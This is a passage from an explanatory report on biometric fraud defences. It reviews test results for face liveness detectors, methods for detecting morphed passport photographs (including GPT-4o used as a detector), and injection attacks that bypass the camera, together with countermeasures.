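Adding scores helps when algorithms miss different images. Suppose four algorithms each score genuine images close to −1, for a total of about −4, and the system flags any total above −3. If three of them give a forgery −0.9 and the fourth gives it +1, indicating certainty that it is an attack, the total is −1.7 and the system flags it. One high score can outweigh three mistaken low ones, provided that the four algorithms rarely give high scores to genuine images. On Type 4 the improvement was only from 13% to 10%, which suggests that the algorithms were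 missing many of the same images.

Adding a weak algorithm can also make a combination less accurate than its best member. In the evasion task, Kakao Brain's algorithm alone caught every Type 5 attack, but combining it with three others, one of which missed 82%, produced a miss rate of 4%. On cropped prints and replays, the combination missed 15%, more than either Kakao's algorithm (12%) or Onfido's (7%), because the other two each missed at least 83%.

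NIST chose the four algorithms from among the top performers on the same images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. An operator who expects an unfamiliar attack can't know in advance which algorithms will detect it well. Still, the improvement on Type 1 is too large to come from that choice alone, and combining detectors from different developers seems a sensible precaution.

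Still images lack the evidence that motion provides, but video gave mixed results when NIST compared the two for the same events. With video, Kakao's miss rate in the impersonation task rose from 1% to 4%, while STCON's fell from 3% to 1%. These changes amount to two or three clips, because there were only 79 attack videos. The test did not include active challenges or special hardware, and it did not cover injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

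### Tests with volunteers and phones

In a 2024 demonstration, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested six active and fifteen passive commercial systems, using phones, 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts, and the worst missed 88%. Screens and printouts are the oldest and most familiar artefacts, and the best algorithms in NIST's test had detected them perfectly a year earlier.

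Honest users had more trouble with active systems than with passive ones. The median active system accepted 85% of them, and the worst accepted 41%. Errors were more than twice as common among people aged 46 and over (20%) as among younger adults (9%). The median passive system made no errors on honest users, though the worst rejected 38%.

DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for six active and twelve passive systems. Eight passive systems met DHS's limit on false alarms, but only one of them, from Paravision, also met the limit on misses, missing 1.7% of attacks. Three active systems met the limit on misses, but only Idemia's met all the limits, with a miss rate of 3.3% and a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

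Paravision (2026) announced that its passive system had outperformed the best active one in security and user experience. That is true if the best active system is Idemia's, but Identy.io's active system stopped every attack, while slightly exceeding the 5% limit on false alarms.

The names of the tracks are also misleading. Systems in the passive track received images that DHS had already collected, whereas those in the active track ran the whole capture with real users. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's system asks for no gestures, so its success is not evidence that blinking or head turns help. It may show that controlling the camera helps, but one product is too few to tell.

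The same company had earlier scored 0% on both kinds of error in iBeta's laboratory tests at Levels 1 and 2. Those results did not predict how often its product would reject honest people in the DHS test, where the false-alarm rate was 3.4% on Android phones and 6% on iPhones.

Attacks that are harder to make are not always harder to detect. DHS divided its attacks into three classes, from simple and cheap (A) to those that need specialised equipment (C). Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from the company Aware stopped every class C attack. The system still exceeded the limit on missed attacks, so it must have let through attacks from class A or B.

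### Bad light and honest users

Howard and colleagues measured how often liveness detectors wrongly flagged honest users as conditions got worse. They collected selfies from 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran nine commercial passive detectors on the images. The vendors had set their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1%. In office light with staff helping, seven of the nine detectors had false-alarm rates below 3% on every phone. Four did when the volunteers took the pictures alone with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light.

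The phone model affected false-alarm rates almost as much as the vendor did. One detector rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Galaxy S22. Across the nine detectors, dim light roughly quadrupled the odds of a false alarm. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a typical system's false-alarm rate at 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in dim light.

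The study did not measure missed attacks, but its findings are relevant to them. Nearly all users are honest, so an operator who receives many complaints may loosen the threshold until the complaints stop. The detector then misses more attacks in all lighting conditions, including those where it used to work well.

### New artefacts and new cameras

Academic studies can test detectors separately on two kinds of unfamiliar input. In one design, researchers train a detector on all but one type of artefact and test it on the type they left out. In another, they train it on one collection of images and test it on a different one, with other cameras, lighting and people. Most of these studies report the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which is 50% for random guessing.

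Detectors often do well on a new artefact recorded in familiar conditions. SiW-Mv2 is a video collection with fourteen types of attack, and *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports an average error of 1.02% on types left out of training. But its detector flagged 6.65% of genuine users when the threshold was strict enough to miss only 1% of attacks. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average error of 3.36% on the same collection. Its error was 0.19% on seven types, including silicone masks and prints, and 3.45% on cosmetics, so the remaining six types must have averaged about 7%.

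*FMA-Net* (2026) combines several kinds of image of the same face. Its average error was 0.66% on known types of artefact and between 0% and 0.37% on four types it had not seen in training, including prints and flexible masks. It did less well on unseen replays. Its good results may come from measuring a property such as flatness, which reveals a print even if the detector has never seen one.

New cameras and surroundings can raise error rates far more. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used four older collections that consist mostly of prints and replays, so the artefacts were broadly the same throughout. They trained image encoders, the parts of larger AI models that turn a picture into numbers, to detect attacks. One of the two best encoders had an average error of 0.4% on new images from the collection it had trained on, but 19.8% on the other three.

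The same researchers tested 16 vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. The models, which had no special training for the task, were asked to rate each picture from 0 (certainly an attack) to 1 (certainly genuine). The best had an average error of 31.1%, and several did no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on one collection and 47.3% on another, so an operator who tested it only on the first would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

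Training helped, but mostly on familiar images. The researchers turned the labels of one collection into 55,534 questions and answers, such as whether a picture showed paper or a display, and trained InternVL3-8B on them together with general questions about faces. Its average error across four collections fell from 31.3% to 13.6%. The error was 3.2% on the collection it had trained on and averaged 17% on the other three. In a method that required less computation, the researchers asked the original model for a yes or no and trained a small classifier on the probabilities behind the answer. This reduced the error on familiar collections but slightly increased it on unfamiliar ones.

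| Detector | What was new | Error on familiar material | Error on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMA-Net | Artefact | 0.66% | 0–0.37% (four types) |
| LLaVA-NeXT encoder, adapted | Collection | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| InternViT-6B encoder, not adapted | Collection | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, trained on questions | Collection | 3.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, classifier on yes/no | Collection | 16.2% | 36.0% |

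The vision-language models had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well much larger models would do. Among the encoders, larger size didn't ensure better results on unfamiliar collections. InternViT-6B was the best of the 30 unadapted encoders on familiar collections, but a much smaller encoder did slightly better on unfamiliar ones.

More varied training data seems to help a great deal. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* also used the four older collections, with the usual design of training on three and testing on the fourth, and its average error was 3.74%. Better methods also help. *CPG-PAD* lists earlier detectors that were trained on two of the collections and tested on another. Six published between 2020 and 2023 had average errors of 20% to 26%, and one from 2024 had an average error of 5.6%. But these collections have been public for years,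 so developers have had many chances to choose methods that happen to suit them.

Researchers also keep finding artefacts that the collections lack. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) adds a thin mask printed with the victim's face, and describes unseen attack types as a persistent problem for detectors. A detector with a low average error on fourteen known types may still miss a new one.

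### Synthetic faces in front of the camera

Most of this evidence concerns AI detectors facing fakes that people made by printing, moulding or holding up a screen. It is relevant to contests between AI systems mainly because it shows how detectors handle unfamiliar inputs. The direct case is a synthetic face shown to the camera on a screen, but even then the detector may be responding only to the screen. Moiré patterns and the edge of a tablet reveal the screen whether the face on it is real or generated. Good results on replays should therefore carry over to generated faces on similar screens, but they don't show that the software can recognise a generated face.

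Active challenges, which ask the user to make a movement such as turning their head, are more vulnerable to AI. They work against recordings because a recording can't respond to the instruction. An attacker using real-time face-swapping software can follow the instruction while the software puts the victim's face over their own. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) examines interactive liveness checks against such swaps. A challenge can still help if the movement causes visible faults in the swapped face, but this depends on flaws in current software and may not last.

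Researchers have begun to study physical and digital forgeries together. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) used 679,097 forged videos covering 14 physical and 40 digital types of attack, and attracted 137 teams. A single detector for both has to look for faults in the generated face and for signs of paper, screens and masks. If a forger bypasses the camera and feeds the video directly into the system, the detector can rely only on faults in the generated face.

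Unlike the people in NIST's archived images, real attackers can often change their artefacts in response to the algorithm they face. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that someone attacking an online identity check works in private and can easily try many times. If the algorithm misses 7% of attacks, ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success. Attempts with the same artefact tend to get similar scores, so the real chance would usually be lower, and a service can reduce it further by limiting the number of attempts.

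## Morphed passport photographs: one image or a comparison

Liveness detection can't stop a traveller who uses a morphed passport photograph, because the traveller is a living person showing their own face. The passport is real too, since a government issued it. Only the photograph is forged, and it resembles both the traveller and the person who applied for the passport.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni introduced this attack to the research literature in their 2014 paper *The Magic Passport*. In the case that most worries border agencies, an accomplice with no criminal record applies for a passport using a photo that blends their own face with a wanted person's. The office issues the passport in the accomplice's name, and the wanted person travels on it. Ngan and Grother call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Its paper, printing and chip are all authentic, so checking them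 doesn't reveal the fraud. Ngan and Grother also cite reports of morphing outside the laboratory, including a 2018 *Spiegel* article about activists who got a photomontage into a passport and a 2022 presentation on morphing in Slovenia.

### Why one photograph can match two people

Face recognition software turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. To compare two photographs, the software measures the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two photographs of one person rarely score 1, because age, lighting and expression also change the arrow's direction. The system therefore accepts any pair that scores above a threshold as the same person.

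A morph exploits that tolerance. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) places a morph's embedding roughly between those of its two contributors. Suppose the contributors look nothing alike, with their arrows at right angles, and the morph lies exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each is then 0.71 (an angle of 45 degrees), so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both people. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop this morph but would also turn away honest travellers whose old or badly lit photographs score below that. If the contributors look alike, with arrows 60 degrees apart, the morph's similarity to each is 0.87, and a threshold high enough to stop it would reject many more honest people.

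NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a public test that has run since 2018, measures this weakness. It sets each face recognition algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people produces a false match, then counts the morphs that match both of the people whose photographs were blended.

Better face recognition hasn't solved the problem. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST told a European workshop in May 2026 that the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over seven years, leading developers had sharply reduced how often their software fails to recognise the same person, but had made little or no progress on morphs. Recognising someone after ten years or in poor light requires software to tolerate differences between photographs, and morphs exploit that tolerance.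 NIST hopes that the morphing problem may disappear if developers learn to tell twins apart. An algorithm that could do this would treat even very similar faces as clearly different, so a face halfway between two people might match neither.

The choice of contributors matters for the same reason. Ngan and Grother note that a blend of a man and a woman usually looks too little like either of them to fool an alert official. Blends of people of the same sex and race and a similar age are much harder to spot, and blends of siblings or twins are harder still.

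### From blended photographs to generated faces

Early morphing tools locate matching landmarks in two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes, and blend the faces around them. This can leave faint double edges, uneven skin texture or impossible shapes around the iris and nostrils. Newer tools use generative models to produce a new face that shares features with both people. Some use generative adversarial networks (GANs), the two-network method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The most recent use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in small steps.

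Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology described this progression at the same workshop. Retouching removes only some of the flaws that landmark tools leave. GANs have similar drawbacks, but diffusion models can avoid them. NIST has added two diffusion methods to its test.

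Older morphing tools still have an advantage for the forger. Ramachandra (2026) points out in *R-FLoRA* that landmark tools combine real pixels and so preserve both people's identity and skin texture, whereas generative models can make the texture somewhat less realistic. Passport offices therefore have to expect both old and new methods.

### Single-image detection

A passport office processing a new application may have only the submitted photograph. Single-image detectors look for traces of morphing in it. They suppress the visible content so that faint irregularities stand out, then summarise what remains as numbers. A classifier trained on labelled photographs converts these numbers into a score.

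Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *FD-MAD*, look for irregularities in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the whole face to the finest detail. In natural photographs, the strength S of the waves falls as their frequency f rises, roughly following a power law, which appears as a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The detector fits the line

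log S(f) = a + b log f

to each photograph and subtracts it from the measured values. The remainder is called the residual. Blending and image generation tend to disturb the middle and high frequencies, so a morph's residual differs from that of a genuine photograph.

A fault in one eye could disappear in an average over the whole face, so the detector repeats the calculation for each eye, the nose and the mouth. A separate classifier for each region estimates the probability that it is genuine. The detector then gives a weight to each of the 16 ways of labelling the four regions as genuine or morphed, and reduces that weight for every pair of regions with different labels. With the setting that Paulo and colleagues chose, labelling one region as morphed and the other three as genuine divides the weight by about 15. This labelling outweighs the all-genuine one only if the classifier for that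 region puts the probability of a morph above about 94%. The final score gives 60% of the weight to the whole face and 40% to the regions.

Ramachandra's detector measures texture directly with a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel's brightness with that of its surroundings to emphasise edges and fine grain. The detector summarises the result for each small patch and combines these summaries with the output of CLIP, a large model already trained to relate images to text. Training adjusts only small added components and leaves CLIP unchanged. When Ramachandra removed the texture measurements, the equal error rate rose from 4.9% to 15.8%, so CLIP's general image features were a poor substitute for them.

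Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues (2026) also use CLIP in *XSA-MAD*, but they compare the photograph with written descriptions of identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. They want the detector to rely less on purely visual cues, which they blame for earlier detectors' poor performance on unfamiliar morphs.

### Morphs from unfamiliar tools

In early results from NIST's test, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*). The one exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one dataset, but the university had also developed the method used to make those morphs.

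Single-image detectors have improved greatly since then, but mainly on morphs made with software they were trained on. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best of them could detect up to 100% of such morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but that the share could fall well below 40% for morphs from unfamiliar software. Detectors of AI-generated images also struggle with images from generators they weren't trained on.

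Academic tests from 2026 show both progress and its limits. Paulo and colleagues trained their detector only on synthetic faces blended with a landmark-based tool. They tested it on FRLL-Morph and MAD22, which both use photographs of real people from the Face Research Lab London Set. The table's last column gives the share of genuine photographs flagged at a threshold that lets through only 1% of the morphs.

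| Morphing tool | Type | Equal error rate, FRLL-Morph | Equal error rate, MAD22 | False alarms at 1% missed, MAD22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Landmark | 0% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| FaceMorph | Landmark | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WebMorph | Landmark | 0% | 18.4% | 86.8% |
| AMSL | Landmark | 0% | – | – |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 9.3% | – | – |
| MIPGAN-I | GAN | – | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| MIPGAN-II | GAN | – | 7.2% | 100% |
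| MorDIFF (added to MAD22) | Diffusion | – | 0% | 0% |

The detector had an equal error rate of 18.4% on the WebMorph images in MAD22 but made no errors on those in the other collection, which were made with the same tool. The main difference is that the people in MAD22 were paired using face recognition software, so that they already looked alike. Blending similar faces probably requires less distortion and so leaves fewer traces. A real forger has good reason to work with an accomplice who looks similar, so the MAD22 result is likely to be the better guide.

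The MIPGAN-II results show how misleading an equal error rate can be. The detector's equal error rate on these morphs is 7.2%, but to catch 99% of them it has to flag every genuine photograph. The detector must therefore have scored some morphs as at least as natural as the most natural genuine photograph.

Diffusion morphs, which Raja considers the hardest to detect, were among the easiest for this detector. MADation, an earlier detector that Paulo and colleagues included for comparison, had an equal error rate of 1.1% on diffusion morphs and 33.4% on MIPGAN-I morphs. How hard a morph is to detect apparently depends on the detector, and a newer morphing tool may leave more of the traces that a given detector measures.

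The whole-face and regional measurements also failed on different tools. On MIPGAN-I, the whole-face score alone had an equal error rate of 1.3%, while the regional score alone did worse than guessing. On MIPGAN-II, the regional score did better, with an equal error rate of 13.2% against 33.0% for the whole-face score. Combining the two scores helped on average, much as combining liveness algorithms did in NIST's test, but slightly worsened results on StyleGAN2.

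Other methods trained on the same synthetic faces also do fairly well. Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues report an equal error rate of 2.92% on GAN morphs. As in liveness detection, though, repeated testing on the same few public collections may make the results look better than they are.

Ramachandra's experiment used the same seven morphing tools for training and testing but different people and cameras. The detector's equal error rate was 7.1% on one new dataset and 15.3% on the other, compared with 12.7% and 20.0% for the best of the nine rival methods. To miss only 1% of morphs, Ramachandra's detector had to flag 18% of genuine photographs in the first dataset and 43% in the second. A detector can therefore make many errors on photographs from a new source, even when it was trained on the same morphing tools.

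The detector MADation had an average error rate of 5.8% in Paulo's test on FRLL-Morph but 49.6% in Ramachandra's, although both sets of test morphs were made from the same London photographs. The two tests used different training data and morphing tools. A detector's published error rate is therefore of little use to an operator unless the operator's photographs and the morphs the detector faces resemble those in the test.

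### Training without morphs from every tool

Developers can't collect examples from tools that don't exist yet. Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana tries to address this problem with SelfMAD, which trains detectors on simulated traces of morphing instead of finished morphs, to teach them general signs of manipulation rather than those specific to one tool. According to Biometric Update, the team found that this improved performance on high-quality morphs and helped detectors generalise.

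The method can only help if new tools leave traces similar to the simulated ones. SelfMAD is self-supervised, meaning that a program creates its own training task. Another comparison suggests that self-supervision doesn't guarantee success, since one self-supervised detector had equal error rates of 31% and 28% on Ramachandra's two new datasets.

*SRL-MAD* (2026) uses a one-class detector, which learns only from genuine photographs and treats anything unusual as suspicious. In principle, it doesn't matter which tool made the morph, but a genuine photograph from a new camera may look unusual too. Ramachandra also tested a one-class detector built around a diffusion model, and its equal error rate was 57% on both new datasets, which is worse than guessing.

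Agencies could also retrain their detectors whenever a new tool appears. Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia warned the workshop that networks updated this way tend to forget what they learned earlier. A forger could then evade detection by returning to an old tool.

Printing and scanning also makes morphs harder to detect. In 2020, Ngan and colleagues printed and scanned the morphs that the Bologna detector had caught well, and its miss rate rose by 49% (apparently percentage points, from 5% to about 54%). Most other detectors flagged nearly every scanned image, whether or not it was a morph. Ramachandra's datasets contain only digital images, so they don't show whether newer methods have overcome this problem.

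In NIST's 2020 test, higher-resolution photographs produced fewer false alarms but more missed morphs at a fixed threshold. An office that sets its threshold on high-resolution images and then receives lower-resolution ones will probably get more false alarms.

### Differential detection

At a border gate, a differential detector compares the passport photograph with a new picture of the traveller. It aligns the faces and computes an embedding for each. In a design published by Scherhag and colleagues in 2020, the software subtracts one embedding from the other and passes the difference to a trained classifier. The difference is small and irregular if both pictures show the same person. If the passport photograph is a morph, the difference should point partly towards the embedding of the other person blended into it.

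A trusted reference photograph can only raise the theoretical limit on detection, and here it helps reveal signs of a second person that the forger can't simply remove. Retouching may remove a ghostly edge, but the passport photograph must still resemble the second person for two people to share it. Ngan and Grother find that differential detectors, which compare the two photographs, perform more consistently across morphing tools for this reason. These detectors usually compare identity, using the same technology as face recognition, rather than look for the artefacts of a particular tool.

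In NIST's 2020 results, even differential detectors had very high miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. One from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, missed at most 16% of morphs on each of six datasets, but only when NIST allowed false alarms on 10% of genuine pairs. By August 2025, the best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing tool. A good single-image detector can do better on morphs made with familiar software, but it has no comparable record on unfamiliar software.

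In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of one of the leading differential detectors, which caught about 72% of morphs and falsely flagged 1% of genuine photographs. If a million photographs included 100 morphs, it would catch 72 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 1 in 140 flagged photographs would be a morph. NIST's public table reports results at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would reduce the false alarms to about 3,000, but the detector would miss more morphs.

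secunet, a German security company, advertises better results for its own differential detector in the NIST test. On high-quality morphs made by hand, it caught 82% at a false-alarm rate of about 1% and 94% at about 4%. The company presents the 94% figure most prominently. With the same million photographs, moving from the first threshold to the second would catch 12 more morphs and add about 30,000 false alarms.

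Ngan suggested that agencies could first run such detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. False alarms would then take up staff time but would not delay anyone at the gate. Such a pilot could also help agencies estimate how common morphs are.

### Reconstructing the other person

Some differential methods try to recover the face of the missing contributor. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni proposed this approach, known as demorphing, in 2018. The principle is simple if one treats faces as quantities that can be added. Let the passport photograph D be an equal blend of an accomplice A and a traveller C, and let the live picture L show C. Then

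2D − L = (A + C) − C = A.

If D is a morph, the calculation produces a different person's face. A genuine photograph of the traveller is nearly equal to L, so the calculation returns the traveller's face. The software can then compare the reconstructed face with the live one.

The formula also shows that demorphing magnifies harmless changes as well as suspicious ones. If the passport photograph is genuine but differs from the live picture by some amount d, because the traveller has aged or the light is poor, the reconstruction differs from the live picture by 2d. The software also has to allow for unequal blends. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki describe one method that tries a series of proportions and examines the pattern of similarity scores.

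Newer methods use generative models to produce cleaner faces. Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented one called SFDemorpher at the May 2026 workshop. *Facial Demorphing from a Single Morph Using a Latent Conditional GAN* (2025) attempts the harder task of recovering both faces without a reference. Earlier methods often returned two near-copies of the morph, or worked only if the training and test morphs came from the same tool. The 2025 method produces two distinct faces and can handle morphs from tools not used in its training. A recovered face could give investigators a lead, unlike a high score from an ordinary detector. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation.

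Jin and colleagues propose the reverse operation. Their software blends the passport photograph with the live picture and measures how much more the result resembles the live picture than the original passport photograph did. They expect the similarity to barely change if both pictures show the same person, and to rise clearly if the passport photograph already contains someone else's face. The method needs no training on morphs.

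This may not add much to ordinary face comparison. If the new blend landed exactly halfway between the two embeddings, the increase would depend only on their original similarity, and the method would rank every pair just as ordinary face comparison does. Any advantage must therefore come from how real blends differ from that midpoint. Jin and colleagues report favourable results on some datasets, but one of the two groups they tested on has only 102 genuine comparisons, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate precisely.

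### A general-purpose model as the detector

General-purpose AI models can also compare two photographs. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra and Li, 2026) examines how much the wording of the instructions, or prompt, affects morph detection by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers gave the model a trusted picture and a passport-style photograph and asked whether the second was a morph.

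GPT-4o wrote 50 prompts. The researchers chose the best one using photographs of 10 people, then tested it on photographs of 40 others, with 40 genuine pairs and 120 morphs. They asked three times about each pair and counted the photograph as a morph if any of the three answers identified it as one. The selected prompt missed 19% of the morphs, compared with 70% for a prompt written by hand. Neither produced a false alarm, but with only 40 genuine pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

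With the handwritten prompt, GPT-4o distinguished morphs from genuine photographs better than its miss rate suggests. It also gave each pair a risk score from 0 to 100, and with a threshold chosen afterwards, these scores had an equal error rate of 10.8%. The model scored most morphs as riskier than genuine photographs but still answered that they were genuine. Changing the prompt lowered the equal error rate to 6.7% and improved the yes-or-no answers far more.

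With the best prompt, GPT-4o missed 23 of the 40 morphs made with the landmark tool and caught all 80 made with GANs or diffusion models. On FRLL-Morph, by contrast, Paulo's detector caught all the landmark morphs and made errors only on those from a GAN.

The selected prompt told the model to look for blending artefacts and inconsistent texture, signs that a single-image detector would use. GPT-4o may therefore have made little use of the trusted picture, and Ramachandra and Li didn't test what happened without it. They suspect that catching the remaining morphs will require more attention to identity. The experiment shows that a test of such a monitor applies only to the prompt used in it, but it can't show how well newer models would do.

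### Where comparison breaks down

Differential detectors depend on face recognition and share some of its weaknesses. Ngan and Grother warn that a genuine pair can score like a morph if the pictures were taken ten or more years apart, or if the person has had an injury or plastic surgery. Poor lighting, an awkward pose or a phone selfie can have the same effect. The live picture is often the worse of the two at a busy gate, and the operator can't simply discard it.

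Some gates record a short video, which lets the software ignore the worst frames or give them less weight. A 2026 competition for video-based morph detection received 24 valid entries. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising but said researchers need larger datasets.

Look-alikes cause the opposite error, a missed morph. If the two contributors are siblings or closely resemble each other, the morph differs little from a genuine photograph of either, so the detector has almost no second identity to find. A threshold low enough to flag the morph would also flag many honest travellers.

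The result also depends on which contributor appears in the reference picture. At the border, the live picture shows the person trying to use the passport. At a renewal, the office's earlier photographs may show the accomplice, whom the morph has to resemble closely enough for the application to be approved. Researchers therefore test the two comparisons separately. The office can't fully trust an earlier photograph that the applicant supplied, because it may also be a morph.

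Adding a morph detector to a gate also increases the number of honest travellers it rejects. Ngan and Grother mention that an agency might compensate by making the face recognition system less strict. That would keep the queue moving but let through more ordinary impostors, who carry someone else's passport.

### How well people do

Human examiners don't reliably catch the morphs that other checks miss. People easily recognise friends and celebrities in very different pictures, but they are surprisingly bad at matching a stranger to a photograph. They may notice at once that a morph of two celebrities looks odd, but a morph of two strangers looks like just another unfamiliar face.

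David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the May 2026 workshop about a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as matches for the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs lowered that rate by only 10%. Whether that figure is relative or in percentage points, the trained observers still accepted more than half. Robertson said that in other studies, people whose jobs involve checking faces did no better than the public. He recommended selecting "super-recognisers", people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, for front-line checks.

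The Norwegian ID Centre trains government staff to spot morphs. Robertson's results suggest that such training won't enable officers to recognise a good morph by eye, but they can still use evidence beyond a general impression of the face.

### What to do after a flag

When a single-image detector flags a photograph, Ngan and Grother recommend looking for visible flaws and then reading the file's metadata, which may record the camera, date, location and editing software. A careless forger may leave the name of a morphing tool there, but clean metadata doesn't prove that the photograph is genuine, because a careful forger will edit it.

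When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with each of their earlier ones. It can also search its whole database. If the photograph is genuine, the search should return earlier pictures of the applicant with very high scores. If it is a morph, the search may return two different people, or one person with a high but reduced score. On a first application, a genuine photograph should match nobody, so even a moderately strong match is suspicious. Many offices already run such searches to catch duplicate applications, but a search can reveal a morph only if at least one contributor is in the database.

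At the border, an officer can take the traveller aside and look for permanent features such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears. A feature that appears in only one picture is a clue, though a scar may be newer than the passport and make-up can hide a mole. The officer can also take a new, high-quality picture and compare three similarity scores. For the suspect photograph M, the original gate picture X and the new picture Y, Ngan and Grother expect

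similarity(M, X) < similarity(M, Y) < similarity(X, Y).

The second score is the most informative. The new picture rules out poor image quality at the gate as the cause of a low score, and ageing is an unlikely cause if the passport was issued recently. If M and Y still match much less well than two pictures of the same person usually do, a morph is more likely.

Ngan and Grother also suggest combining checks when an application arrives. An agency could search a database, compare the photograph with earlier ones, and run both single-image and differential detection. Agreement among the four checks strengthens the case, but less than if they were independent, because three of them depend on face recognition. An honest applicant whose face has changed a lot could do badly on all three.

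Fingerprints and iris scans provide more independent evidence. Some countries collect them in person and store them in the passport, which makes them harder to manipulate. If a wanted person resembles the morph, their fingerprints still won't match those in the passport, unless the accomplice found a way to enrol the wanted person's fingerprints as well.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

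Ngan and Grother regard keeping morphs out of passports as one of the most effective defences. In the most trusted arrangement, an official photographs the applicant in person. To reduce travel, a country can authorise trained and vetted photographers at post offices or town halls, who send the picture directly to the passport agency so that the applicant has no chance to alter it.

Unattended equipment is less secure. A photo booth can encrypt each picture and send it straight to the agency, but an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph to the camera. The booth therefore needs liveness detection, which is less reliable on unfamiliar artefacts. A phone app needs the same protection and must also detect video substituted for the camera's feed.

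Supervised photography protects only new passports. Older ones may remain valid for years, and a border agency must also accept passports from countries that still let applicants submit their own photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to supervise photography, which would spare their holders false alarms and leave staff more time for other travellers.

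## Injected video and proof of origin

When an applicant takes a passport photo with a phone app, the app is supposed to send the agency data from the phone's camera. An attacker who controls the phone can send other data instead. This injection attack removes most of the cues that liveness detectors use, because nobody holds a print, screen or mask in front of the lens.

*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains why forgers want to bypass the camera. A deepfake shown on a tablet loses quality when the camera films it, and good liveness detectors easily recognise the tablet. If the attacker passes off the same deepfake as the camera's own video, it keeps its quality and there is no tablet to recognise.

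The only remaining evidence is faults in the face, and there may be none. The European technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) lists unmodified recordings of the victim among the materials that attackers inject, alongside deepfakes and wholly artificial faces. Such a recording shows a real, living face filmed by a real camera. If these recordings resemble the videos that honest users send, the total variation distance between the two, measured on the picture alone, is close to 0, and a detector that uses only the picture can do little better than guess. The monitor has to establish whether the video came from this phone's camera during this session.

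An attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat it many times, whereas presentation attacks usually take manual work, according to experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Carta cites a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, a figure from iProov, which sells defences against them. Without the starting number, an operator can't use that percentage to work out how common attacks are, and therefore what share of alarms would be correct.

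### Delivery method and forged material

CEN/TS 18099 treats an injection attack as having two parts, a method of delivering data and the forged material delivered. Carta divides the methods into two groups. The attacker either presents the app with a false camera, which may be software or hardware, or replaces a real camera's images on their way to the rest of the system.

The distinction is useful because the attacker needs both parts to work. Suppose one defence misses 10% of false cameras and another misses 20% of forged faces. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of attacks get past both. But using both also causes more false alarms. If each defence wrongly flags 5% of honest users, again independently, and the system rejects anyone flagged by either, it rejects almost 10% of them. CEN recommends using both kinds of defence but warns that heavy security can make a system inconvenient.

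| What the system checks | Examples | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Device and app | Signs of a modified phone or of a computer imitating one | The attacker controls the software that reports on the device |
| Video stream | Resolution, timing, response to camera settings | The false camera behaves like a real one |
| Response to a challenge | A head turn or change of focus chosen at random | Software produces the response live |
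| Content | Blur around the mouth, abrupt cuts in a voice | The forgery has no known fault, or the recording is genuine |

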